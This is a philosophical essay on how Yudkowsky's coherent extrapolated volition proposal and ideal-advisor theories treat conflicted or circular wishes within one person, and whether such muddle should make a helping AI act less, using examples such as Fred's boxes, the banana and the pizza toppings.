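# Conflict and ambivalence in one person's idealized wishes, and whether an AI should then hold back

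## Extrapolated wishes and what it means for them to be muddled

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) uses this idea to propose what a superintelligent AI should do, supposing that someone knew how to build one and give it a chosen goal. The AI would work out everybody's extrapolated volition and act where these agree. But even one person's wishes may still conflict after extrapolation, and then "do what this person would really want" is no longer a clear instruction. Yudkowsky calls such conflict muddle.

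### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's usage, is for box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

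Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what went wrong. Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B. He would look back on taking A and wish he had taken B, but not the other way round. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. If he had known the diamond was in box B, he would have chosen B. These are four different tests (happiness, regret, underlying aim and informed choice), but they all favor the same box here, so there is no need to decide which one defines volition. Muddled cases are harder partly because some of the tests no longer identify a choice.

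Even a perfectly clear volition can be served in more than one way. The friend could tell Fred to ask for the other box, let him look inside both, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

### Idealization

The step from decision to volition runs through idealization, the imagined improvement of a person's knowledge, reasoning and self-knowledge. Yudkowsky's formula for it has three parts that apply to one person taken alone. (A fourth, growing up "farther together", brings in other people.)

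The diamond case illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster applies to someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a simpler way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The third part, being more the person one wishes to be, is the most contentious. Suppose Fred decides to murder a man called Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. The extrapolation gives one part of Fred priority over another, and the justification is that Fred himself wants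 to become that kind of person.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on the same proposal, restates the three directions as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means self-knowledge and some self-control. His example of reflectivity is a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts from goodness of heart. When he sees a printout of his emotions, he finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and changes his mind. Yudkowsky concedes that self-control raises the further problem of which parts of the self should control which others, and for someone whose parts disagree, this is most of the difficulty.

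Philosophers had similar ideas long before. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* lists reflective equilibrium and ideal-advisor theories as the closest antecedents. In reflective equilibrium, described by John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they fit. In the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, a better-informed version of the person supplies the standard. Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences" are the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, while calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that there seems to be no easy way to work out these ideal preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Yudkowsky's account does not make this easier. He imagines an AI using a detailed model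 of the mind to approximate what would happen if one inserted new knowledge, had the person sit and think for a year, and checked their opinion after fifty years of growing up, but nobody has a procedure for doing this.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three things that can make the result of an extrapolation hard to use. He warns that they are "ad hoc" and that he expects to replace them with something more elegant.

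*Spread* is unpredictability about which wish the extrapolation would produce. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, or fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree with it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stay at short distance, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

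*Muddle* is self-contradiction or inconsistency within one extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's example, if you got a banana tomorrow, you would not want it, but if you did not get one, you would complain indignantly that you had wanted a banana. You would accept neither outcome. Muddle can occur without spread, since an observer could predict both reactions with certainty, and without distance, since anyone can understand them.

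In his other example, which returns to the boxes, Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered if he found box A empty. If Fred had said "give me A, and if I'm wrong I'll live with it", his wish would be clear, though unwise. His actual wish is muddled because he won't give any instruction for the case where he is wrong, but would still resent the outcome. A helper can still imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is, but the real Fred refuses to consider that information.

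Yudkowsky writes that muddle "measures" inconsistency, and he later treats it as a matter of degree, but he gives no unit or formula. He does not assume that idealization would remove muddle, and he explains in a remark reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the word "coherent" in the proposal's name does not guarantee that an extrapolated volition will be coherent.

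### Three forms of muddle

The definition covers at least three kinds of conflict, and they have different structures.

One kind of muddle is a preference cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher George Schumm. An agent chooses among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. She has a sensible reason for each preference, but the three preferences form a cycle.

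The standard argument that cyclic preferences are a defect is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector with such preferences owns stamp A. She pays ten cents to swap it for C, which she prefers, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of her earlier swaps, and a real collector might notice and stop. Still, an AI that granted each swap she asked for would have satisfied a preference every time and done her no good.

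A divided will is another kind of conflict. People have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. The usual example is the smoker who wants not to want cigarettes. If he stands entirely against the craving, his will is not divided in the sense that matters here, and it is clear enough which side a helper should take. The hard case is the smoker who also half wants to go on being someone who smokes, and so is divided about which desire should move him. Harry Frankfurt calls this ambivalence. It can exist even when there are only two options and therefore no possible cycle.

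The banana is an example of the remaining form, wishes that reverse once granted. The conflict is between two sets of preferences, each of which is consistent. A person who has the banana would rather not have it, but the same person without it would want it, so the helper's action determines which preferences the person ends up with. This differs from an ordinary change of taste. Someone who loved a dish in youth and cannot stand it in old age may have eaten it while he liked it, and then he has nothing to complain about.

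Fred's refusal to hear about box B doesn't exactly fit any of these. It is closest to a divided will, since he wants the diamond but also doesn't want to be corrected.

### What muddle is easily confused with

Someone who is indifferent between two options regards each as at least as good as the other, so she is content with either. The indifferent collector would not pay ten cents for a swap, a person indifferent about bananas would not complain both times, and a smoker who did not care which of his desires won would not be ambivalent. The one awkward case is a long chain of indifferences. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent at every step, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference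 is intransitive because she cannot taste a single grain of sugar, not because her desires conflict.

Incomparability is harder to distinguish from muddle, because it also feels like being torn. Here, two options are incomparable when neither is preferred and they are not equally good either. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower case.) The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Philosophers dispute what this shows. Some attribute it to ignorance of the options or to vagueness in the word "better", while Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside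 better, worse and equal. On any of these readings the person lacks a settled ranking, whereas the collector with a cycle has a definite preference about every pair, which causes her trouble. Unlike the banana-eater, the would-be lawyer need not reverse her view once she has the job. Incomparability comes closest to a divided will, but a person can find two careers incomparable without objecting to her own desire for either.

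Plain error can also look like a cycle, because people answer inconsistently when they are tired or careless. Suppose someone's true ranking is A, B, C, and she gives the wrong answer one time in five, independently, on each of the three pairs. Her answers will form a cycle in 16% of runs. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show that this kind of problem is general: noise in a person's preferences and noise in their responses can combine to make someone who simply maximizes expected value look systematically averse to risk. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, reanalyzed data from the brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues and reclassified its participants, because they thought the study's index of inconsistency wasn't based on any model of how choices vary. One of their two criteria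 allows a person's ranking to fluctuate from moment to moment as long as it never contains a cycle. The other requires that the options the person chooses more often in each pair fit a single ranking.

Yudkowsky writes that numerous experiments in behavioural economics demonstrate cyclic preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of many human and animal data sets in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce. Both can be true, because an experimenter can choose three options so that each pair draws attention to a different feature. But it would be rash to diagnose a cycle from one round of answers. Similar caution applies to a divided will or a reversing wish, since a passing mood is not ambivalence and a single complaint is weak evidence that a wish would reverse.

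Finally, the AI may be unsure about the person. It might give even odds to "she wants the banana" and "she doesn't", where either wish would be clear if the AI could find out which she has. More evidence about her would help in that case. It would not help if the AI were already 99% sure that she is muddled, because muddle, at least in the banana case, would remain even with perfect knowledge of her. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction for whole populations, between an AI's confidence in its approximation and the agreement or disagreement that a perfect extrapolation would show. His notion of spread blurs this distinction somewhat, because it counts unknown facts as well as real randomness.

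### Whether muddle weakens the warrant to act

An AI's justification for carrying out someone's extrapolated wish is supposed to be that the person would want it done. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a muddled wish gives the AI less reason to intervene. This seems reasonable when the wish really is in conflict. If the person would object to the result whatever the AI did, the claim that they would have wanted it is a weak justification.

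Yudkowsky's later page suggests another attitude, that the conflict is a problem for the helper to solve or work around. It describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky counts refusing to deal with this person as unhelpful. The helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. Or the helper could leave the toppings to them and make sure that the pizza is not poisoned, since their wishes on that point are not muddled.

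The two attitudes may suit different cases. Getting a pizza topping wrong does little harm and is easy to fix next time, but much of what an AI might do for someone has more serious consequences and is harder to change. Withholding, which means not acting on a wish because it is conflicted, also has a drawback. If the AI does nothing, the person in the banana example doesn't get a banana, and they complain about that too.

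## How coherent extrapolated volition treats a muddled wish

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, the AI still counts muddled wishes but gives them less weight than clear ones. He wrote the rules for combining the wishes of everyone alive, and he says explicitly that the AI would extrapolate the volition of a population, not of any one individual. Applying the rules to one person with her own AI therefore goes beyond their stated purpose. This is a fairly natural extension, since her wish is muddled or clear before anyone combines it with other people's, but some of the rules fit her case much better than others.

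### The rules for "yes" and "no"

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, which must be unmuddled and unspread "in the domain of agreement" and must not face strong disagreement. Coherence rises when more people actively agree, or when individuals hold a wish with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy". It falls when more people actively disagree. A torn person's wish might have its weight reduced twice, once for the muddle and once for the unsettled philosophy, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain whether he intends both reductions.

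The phrase about the domain means that the AI shouldn't disregard a person's wishes on one subject because she is muddled about another. The banana-eater is muddled about bananas, but her wish not to be poisoned by one can be as clear as anyone's.

Coherence then determines influence, Yudkowsky's word for what the AI does on people's behalf. The more of the future an action would settle, the more agreement the AI needs. Modest agreement is enough to rule out one specific outcome, since nearly everything else stays possible, but steering people into one specific outcome takes a great deal of agreement because it closes off nearly everything else. Muddle, spread and distance all weaken a wish, but they weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to be "conservative" about a "yes" and to "listen carefully" for a "no".

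Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone today can understand. He thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but may not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

This is a good argument about distance and spread, the two quantities Yudkowsky names when he restates the principle after the example. He leaves muddle out of the restatement and never argues for it separately. The reasoning doesn't easily extend to muddle. A distant future self who warns of regret may know something the present self does not, so the warning is worth heeding even without an explanation. But the banana-eater would complain whether or not she got a banana, so her objection to having one gives the AI very little reason to withhold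 it.

Which wishes count as a "yes" can also be unclear. "Give me a banana" and "don't leave me without a banana" ask for the same thing, but an AI that went by the wording would discount one more heavily than the other. Yudkowsky's remarks about narrow outcomes suggest that it is better to judge a wish by how much of the future the AI would have to control to grant it. By that test, a smoker's "never let me smoke again" is closer to a "yes", because granting it could mean managing his behavior for decades.

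### Muddled objections

Yudkowsky adds in a parenthesis that the strength of opposition decreases if the opposition is muddled. Muddle therefore lowers a person's power to stop the AI as well as their power to direct it. It makes the AI less likely to act on a person's own wish, but more likely to act over her objection to something that other people clearly want.

Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter standard than an AI. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. A friend who followed this advice would accept Fred's protest without first checking whether it was consistent. Yudkowsky supposes that different precautions would apply to an AI.

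The rule of giving muddled objections less weight is also the one most open to abuse. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are writing a superintelligent AI and honestly fear making a mistake. They would advise him to extrapolate people to medium distance, "even against the force of muddled short-distance opposition", because they expect that everyone would have accepted Islam by then. He means this as a test of whether his method is fair to people who disagree with him. It also shows how convenient the rule is for someone who already feels sure where reflection leads, since present objections will look to him like confusion. The rule is only safe if the measure of muddle doesn't depend on what the person is objecting to.

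### When the AI should not guess

Discounts don't help if the extrapolation yields nothing intelligible. Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. Friendly AI is his name for an AI built to be good for people, and when there is too much chaos, a "young" one (presumably one that has not yet shown it can be trusted with such questions) "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. He wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", but he doesn't say how much chaos is too much.

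He returns to the point in the questions and answers at the end of the paper. Asked how the process forces individual volitions to cohere, he replies that it doesn't. He says there may be nothing humanity can be said to want in this sense, and that forcing a confident answer anyway is "a huge no-no".

He does allow a limited second attempt. The AI may vary how far it extrapolates people and try one alternative order for the steps of the extrapolation. If neither produces coherence, it should fail. He requires the search to cover few possibilities, look only for coherence, stop at an adequate result rather than seek the best one, and never create coherence where none exists. A person he calls the Last Judge must also check that the answer makes sense. The search must be small because "want" has many plausible definitions, and an AI that tried enough of them would eventually find one that made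 almost anybody look consistent.

This rule fits the case of one person with one AI better than the others do, since it doesn't require a population. Its weakness is that it has the AI turn to the programmer. A programmer can find a bug in the extrapolation or supply a missing fact. But if the person would in fact object to either outcome, the programmer has no better way than the AI to find out what she really wants, and can only decide for her.

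### An illustrative calculation

Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the one here is only an illustration and is not from his paper. Let *m* be how muddled a wish is, from 0 (perfectly clear) to 1 (completely muddled). A "no" keeps a fraction (1 − *m*) of its full strength, and a "yes" keeps (1 − *m*)². Both shrink as muddle grows, but the "yes" shrinks faster, which is all that his text requires.

| Muddle (*m*) | A "yes" of strength 10 | A "no" of strength 10 | How many times stronger a "yes" must be to match an equally muddled "no" |
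|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |

The last column, 1 / (1 − *m*), is the most useful one for a single person. If she wants something and objects to it equally strongly, any muddle will keep the AI from acting. At *m* = 0.5, her desire must be twice as strong as her objection before the AI acts, and at 0.8 it must be five times as strong.

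The weaker veto matters when her wish conflicts with somebody else's. Suppose her neighbor clearly wants to cut down a tree on their shared boundary, with strength 6, and she objects with strength 10. If her objection is clear, the tree stays. Now suppose she would complain about the bare view if the tree went and about the shade if it stayed, so that *m* = 0.5. Although she minds just as much as before, her objection falls to 5 and the tree comes down.

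Yudkowsky offers one comparison with figures in it: a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. To put numbers on this, give the minor preference a strength of 1 and the strong one a strength of 5, and let muddle reduce the majority's weight to a fifth. The majority scores 60 × 1 × 0.2 = 12, and the minority scores 10 × 5 × 1 = 50. (In the scheme above, a fifth of the weight corresponds to a muddle of 0.8 for a "no" and about 0.55 for a "yes".)

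With these strengths, the result depends on the muddle. If the majority had been clear, it would have scored 60 and beaten the minority's 50. If the majority is asking for something, a muddle of only about 0.09 is enough to reverse that. Different strengths would give a different answer. "Countered" means only that the AI doesn't carry out what the majority wanted, not necessarily that the minority gets its own way.

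In the paper, muddle describes a person's whole volition on a subject, so the paper doesn't support doing the same weighing within one person, with many weak, confused desires against a single firm resolution. A smoker's craving and his resolution to quit may each be consistent on its own. The conflict is between them, so muddle can't be assigned to the craving alone. The rules can give an AI reason to be slower to act for him, but no basis for choosing which side to favor.

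### Yudkowsky's retreat

By the time he published the paper, Yudkowsky no longer fully accepted these rules. He explains that he had been mixing up two purposes. One was to describe a lasting arrangement that people might enjoy living under, which he calls a Nice Place to Live. The other was to describe an "initial dynamic", the first process the AI runs, which is meant to find out what people would want to replace it with. He came to see the rules about coherence and influence as part of describing a Nice Place to Live.

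Yudkowsky worried that if every change needs broad, clear agreement, and objections count for more than requests, people may never agree strongly enough to move far from whatever the programmers happened to set up. He thought compromise was acceptable for writing ordinary rules but not for writing the rules about rules, because compromise is almost impossible to remove if people must compromise on how to remove it. He thought a sufficiently strong win should perhaps be able to rewrite the process entirely. The old rules might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they don't create "inertial mud", demand unrealistic unanimity, or otherwise make the next version harder to write well.

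In the illustrative scheme, inertia builds up quickly. Suppose that changing one of the AI's rules takes a score of 6. A clear wish of strength 7 succeeds, but a wish of strength 10 with a muddle of only 0.25 scores 5.6 and fails. Someone with a few misgivings could therefore want a change much more than another person does and still not get it. The same could happen to someone who half wants to change how her AI treats her ambivalence, and her ambivalence would then help to keep the existing treatment in place.

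In his retraction, Yudkowsky objects only to building the discounts into the starting point, where they might be hard to remove. He never takes back the idea that a muddled wish gives weaker authority to act, and he repeats the ban on forced answers in the questions and answers. But it would be wrong to cite the faster weakening of "yes", or the discount on muddled objections, as his settled view. He left the superseded passage in to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

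### Acting only on the coherent parts

In an August 2008 comment, quoted on LessWrong's page on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky gave a shorter rule. A Friendly AI run on "an extrapolated human" should "only act on the coherent parts". Where there are "multiple attractors", it should "hold satisficing avenues open" and "not try to decide itself".

The singular "human" means that the rule applies to one person's wishes before anyone combines them with other people's. An attractor is a point where a person's reflection could come to rest. To satisfice is to settle for what is good enough, so a satisficing avenue leads to an acceptable life, though perhaps not the best one.

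The comment covers two situations that call for different behavior. In the first, a person might, after long reflection, settle on either becoming a nun or raising a family. Either life could suit the person she would by then have become, and neither involves any muddle. Yudkowsky called this spread in 2004, and even then he wanted options left open where the future was unpredictable. The AI can keep her healthy and out of debt, which both lives need, and leave the choice to her, although some options close while she thinks. In the second situation, part of what she wants is incoherent, so the AI doesn't act on that subject because there is no consistent wish to carry out.

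The 2004 rules discount a muddled wish, so it can still get through if it is strong enough and nobody objects much. At *m* = 0.25, a wish of strength 10 still scores 5.6, which could be enough for something small. The 2008 rule instead sorts wishes into coherent and incoherent parts, regardless of how strongly they are felt. The practical difficulty is deciding how to divide a person's wishes into parts. For example, "she wants pizza" may be coherent even if "she wants onions on it" is not.

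### Helping someone whose preferences run in a circle

On the later wiki page, Yudkowsky deals with incoherence at two scales. At the larger scale, he asks what to do if extrapolating people's volitions gives incoherent answers. The AI should ignore the places where this happens, but if it happens everywhere, "you probably picked a silly way" to define an extrapolated volition and should think again. For example, a Friendly AI should stop another AI from turning everything into paperclips, because people coherently want not to be destroyed that way, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people want many different ones. If an algorithm found no coherent preference against being destroyed, Yudkowsky would suspect that the algorithm was wrong.

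This suspicion is also useful in the individual case, because a finding of muddle may result from a faulty method. If an AI concluded that a woman had no consistent wish about whether to eat this week, it would more likely have misread her than be right. He applies the same test to the idea of helping. He says one could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they currently like, and that a philosophy that doesn't count this as help, because it isn't perfectly coherent, has the wrong definition of help.

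A smaller-scale example is a person whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms are circular. Yudkowsky offers four good responses, which rely on quite different ideas of what the person wants.

Offering all three toppings at once still relies on the person's own choice and avoids the pairwise comparisons that cause the trouble. It works if they would pick the same one each time, which the three pairwise preferences do not guarantee.

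The helper could instead replace preference with happiness by measuring how much the person would enjoy each topping, down to the neurotransmitters, and offering the one they would enjoy most. Yudkowsky evidently doesn't want happiness to override everything else, since his examples of less helpful behavior include giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best to them. So enjoyment may break a tie among toppings the person accepts, but it can't justify one they reject on principle.

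A helper who only guards against poison acts on the clear wish but not the muddled one, as the 2008 comment recommends.

The most ambitious response is to work out what the person would ask for once they knew about their own circle. But if the answer varies wildly with how one explains the idea to them, Yudkowsky says the helper should fall back on one of the other three responses. He is conceding that an informed version of the person may have no stable answer, though this leaves open how often that would happen.

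Besides the pepperoni and the refusal to help, his list of less helpful responses includes making error noises like a film robot and serving green peppers because the helper likes them. This person would rather have any of the three toppings than green peppers, so their preferences have a coherent part, which the word "circular" can hide. A helper who picked one of the three by rolling a die would respect that part. The person might still have preferred one of the others, but that would be true of any topping the helper served.

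The list looks much more willing to act than the 2004 rules, partly because of the setting. The person clearly wants pizza. If the helper does nothing, the person goes hungry, so refusing is no safer than choosing, and a wrong topping does little harm.

However, two of the four responses have the helper select a topping in the very area where the person's wishes are incoherent. That goes beyond leaving avenues open, and it is in tension with Yudkowsky's own advice, a little earlier on the same page, that a Friendly AI should not interfere with people's toppings. The best way to reconcile them is to distinguish a helper whom somebody has asked for food from a superintelligence that is setting the terms on which everybody lives. The helper has a request to answer, while the superintelligence can leave toppings alone without depriving anyone. An AI that served one person might be in either position,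 depending on whether she had asked it for something.

### Does extrapolation finish the job?

All of this assumes that one person's volition can still be incoherent after extrapolation. LessWrong users debated this assumption in April 2026, in an exchange that began as a disagreement about terminology. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) used "CEV", short for coherent extrapolated volition, to mean what a single man would want if he could learn anything and make himself wiser. A commenter objected that one person has only an extrapolated volition, and that "coherent" applies when the volitions of many people are combined.

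The commenter also made a more substantial claim, that extrapolation "fully" resolves any inconsistencies within an individual. One would point them out to the person's idealized self and ask how to resolve them. The example was someone who values the feeling of heat in their mouth, without knowing that it can come from high temperature or from spice. Once they learn this, they could value the temperature, the spiciness, both or neither. They might ask which they would have come to value if they had known the difference from the start. They might even want several extrapolations of themselves, each with a percentage weight. The commenter left the decision to the person, as "a choice that’s not ours to make".

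A reply quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 comment argued that coherence is mostly, but not solely, about combining people. This is a correct reading of Yudkowsky. In the 2008 comment, he describes running the AI on one extrapolated human and acting only on the coherent parts, which would be an odd instruction if every extrapolated human were fully coherent. The 2004 definition requires individual volitions to be unmuddled *after* extrapolation, which would be unnecessary if extrapolation always removed muddle. The proviso about the pizza-eater, whose answer may change with the explanation, also supports this reading.

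The 2004 paper also gives the commenter some support. Yudkowsky wanted each volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI would check whether Fred wants a certain desire included in his volition before working out what that volition implies. If Fred would exclude one side of a conflict, he has removed the conflict himself. Yudkowsky adds that the process can't rely on wisdom Fred doesn't have yet, so it has to start from the present Fred and proceed in rounds, with each improved version judging the next step. He says that such rounds can reach a steady state, but he does not show that they always do, or that there is only one.

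The commenter's own example of Fred, who won't hear about box B, raises a problem for his position. Suppose the AI respects how Fred wishes to be extrapolated. Fred wishes that nobody tell him about box B, so the refusal that muddled his volition remains. The AI could instead inform an imaginary Fred and ask him, and he would presumably choose box B. But then the AI has overruled the real Fred on the one thing he was adamant about, which was how to find out what he wants.

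The heat example doesn't remove the difficulty either. A person who asks for two extrapolations, weighted at, say, 60% and 40%, has told the AI clearly how to represent their divided values, but the AI must still decide what to cook for dinner. It could make something both warm and spicy. If the two extrapolated versions of the person wanted incompatible things, the AI would need a further rule for acting on a 60–40 split. One candidate is the 2008 advice to keep acceptable avenues open.

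Another participant in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, who had worked on proposals for such a process, complained that nobody has defined it precisely enough to say what it would produce. This complaint also applies to the claim about individuals. If extrapolation means continuing until the person is consistent, it resolves every inconsistency by definition, but it may never finish, or may finish only by changing the person a great deal. If it means giving someone more knowledge, time and self-control, whether they end up consistent depends on the person.

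### How far the versions agree

The texts agree that the AI must not settle a person's conflict by its own taste. That is what is wrong in the green peppers case. Both sides of the 2026 exchange also accept this, since the commenter leaves the choice to the idealized person and Yudkowsky, in his 2008 comment, forbids the AI to make it. They disagree about whether the person will always have made a choice for the AI to follow.

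Some of the other differences arise because the two texts describe different kinds of AI. The 2004 instruction to stop and call a programmer is for an early system. On the later page, Yudkowsky describes an ideal target for a superintelligence whose builders are already very confident that they can align it, and he warns against trying it first. Such a system can reasonably work out what a confused pizza-eater would ask for. It is reasonable for an early system to admit that it doesn't know, and it shouldn't treat the pizza list, which was meant for a far more reliable system, as permission to resolve serious conflicts.

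The advice still varies widely in the banana case. Under the 2004 rules, the wish for a banana and the objection to it are equally muddled, but the objection weakens less, so the AI leaves the banana alone. If the advice to hold avenues open is extended from competing endpoints to this case, the AI might leave a banana where the person can reach it. Following the pizza list, it might tell an imagined version of the person about the pattern and ask what they would like done. Which of these is best depends on facts about the person that the word "muddle" does not capture.

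The later texts do not replace the rule about muddled objections. The wiki page repeats the comparison between a large group with a weak preference and a small group with a strong one, but it leaves out muddle and counts only the strength of the preferences. The 2008 comment covers what the AI may act on but not what may stop it. If someone has a clear wish for an operation and a confused but intense dread of it, an AI could treat the wish as the coherent part and go ahead, or it could conclude that the dread leaves her with no coherent wish about the operation. The 2004 discount would at least have given the dread some weight, but Yudkowsky demoted that discount within days of writing it, and the later rules do not establish which reading is correct.

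## Whether full information and reflection would remove the conflict

If a properly idealized person could not be divided, any conflict an AI found in her wishes would only show that it had stopped the extrapolation too soon or designed it badly. The AI would have a reason to check its work, but no reason to treat her wish as weaker. Philosophers have examined idealized people closely in debates about ideal-advisor theories and similar accounts of a person's good. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions: a person's good must have some link to what moves her, and her motives improve when she knows the facts. Whether the improved person could still be torn depends largely on what the philosopher includes in the idealization besides knowledge of the facts.

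### Idealization with and without coherence

Peter Railton's 1986 account idealizes a person in fairly few ways. It identifies a person's good with what that person "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, made no cognitive errors and never lapsed in instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, uses an example to explain the double "want". A man who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times. His fully informed counterpart already knows them and doesn't want to look them up, but would want the uninformed man to do it.

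Instrumental rationality may rule out a preference cycle, since someone who pays for a series of trades that leaves him where he started is pursuing his ends badly. But it doesn't determine which of two incompatible ends a person should give up.

David Lewis's 1989 account is no stricter about coherence. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. This gives a clear answer for a smoker who simply wants to be rid of his craving. But if he also half wants to remain a smoker, imagining both futures vividly might strengthen both wishes.

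In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith requires more than full information. His fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent and unified. *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008) describes the requirement that desires be systematically justifiable as Smith's addition to Bernard Williams's account of deliberation. The method resembles reflective equilibrium. Suppose someone wants to visit her mother, cook for a sick neighbor and write to a lonely friend. A general desire to look after people close to her would make sense of all three, so she has reason to acquire it. Her wish to ignore her brother's phone calls doesn't fit with that general desire, so she has some reason to drop it. On this view, a person who is still torn is not yet fully rational.

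Ordinary reflection often does resolve such conflicts. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Francene, who prefers a vacation in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who pays to trade tickets accordingly. After reflecting on what this costs her, she settles on ranking New York first, San Francisco second, and Los Angeles third. Few people in her position would consider their earlier circular preferences a deep fact about who they are.

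*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) quotes Smith as also holding that claims about reasons can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires, and that we may have some confidence that they would. Smith has different people in mind, but the claim would also cover two idealized versions of the same woman. Both are fully rational creatures, so they should agree about what she is to do in her circumstances.

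Sobel contends that Smith does not adequately justify either claim, and Hills argues that rational deliberation need not include making one's desires systematic. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his earlier book gave the wrong answer about what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. These objections have less force against a more modest view. Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, describes a rational agent as disposed towards coherence, and someone can have that disposition without ever making her desires fully coherent.

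Even Smith's full requirement can leave the conflict unresolved. A woman might half want to live quietly near her family and half want to spend her life at sea. Either desire could be the center of a unified set, so she could become coherent by giving up either one. If most of her other desires fit life at home, Smith can say that she should give up the sea. But if they support both sides about equally, the demand for coherence gives her a reason to give up one of the two desires, but no reason to give up either one in particular.

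### Conflicts that knowledge leaves alone, and conflicts it creates

Williams gave a reason to expect conflicts of desire to survive full knowledge. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he compared them with conflicts of belief. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other will tend to hold at least one of them less firmly, because they cannot both be true. Discovering a conflict between desires does not weaken them in this way, so the woman can learn beyond doubt that she cannot have both the family and the sea and still want both as much as before. The desire she does not act on may persist as regret.

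Williams shows that knowledge need not weaken a desire, but a person can keep both desires without being muddled. She could want both lives, firmly rank one above the other and regret the loss. An argument for muddle also has to show that knowledge need not produce a ranking.

Many people who define value by idealization also believe that facts alone never determine what to want for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that, if they are right, a person whose present knowledge can't settle a conflict between two of her basic values won't settle it by knowing everything, because the additional facts won't determine what to value either. Someone who instead thinks there are independent truths about value could include them in the full information, and those truths might well settle the conflict. But that person has less need of idealization to say what is good.

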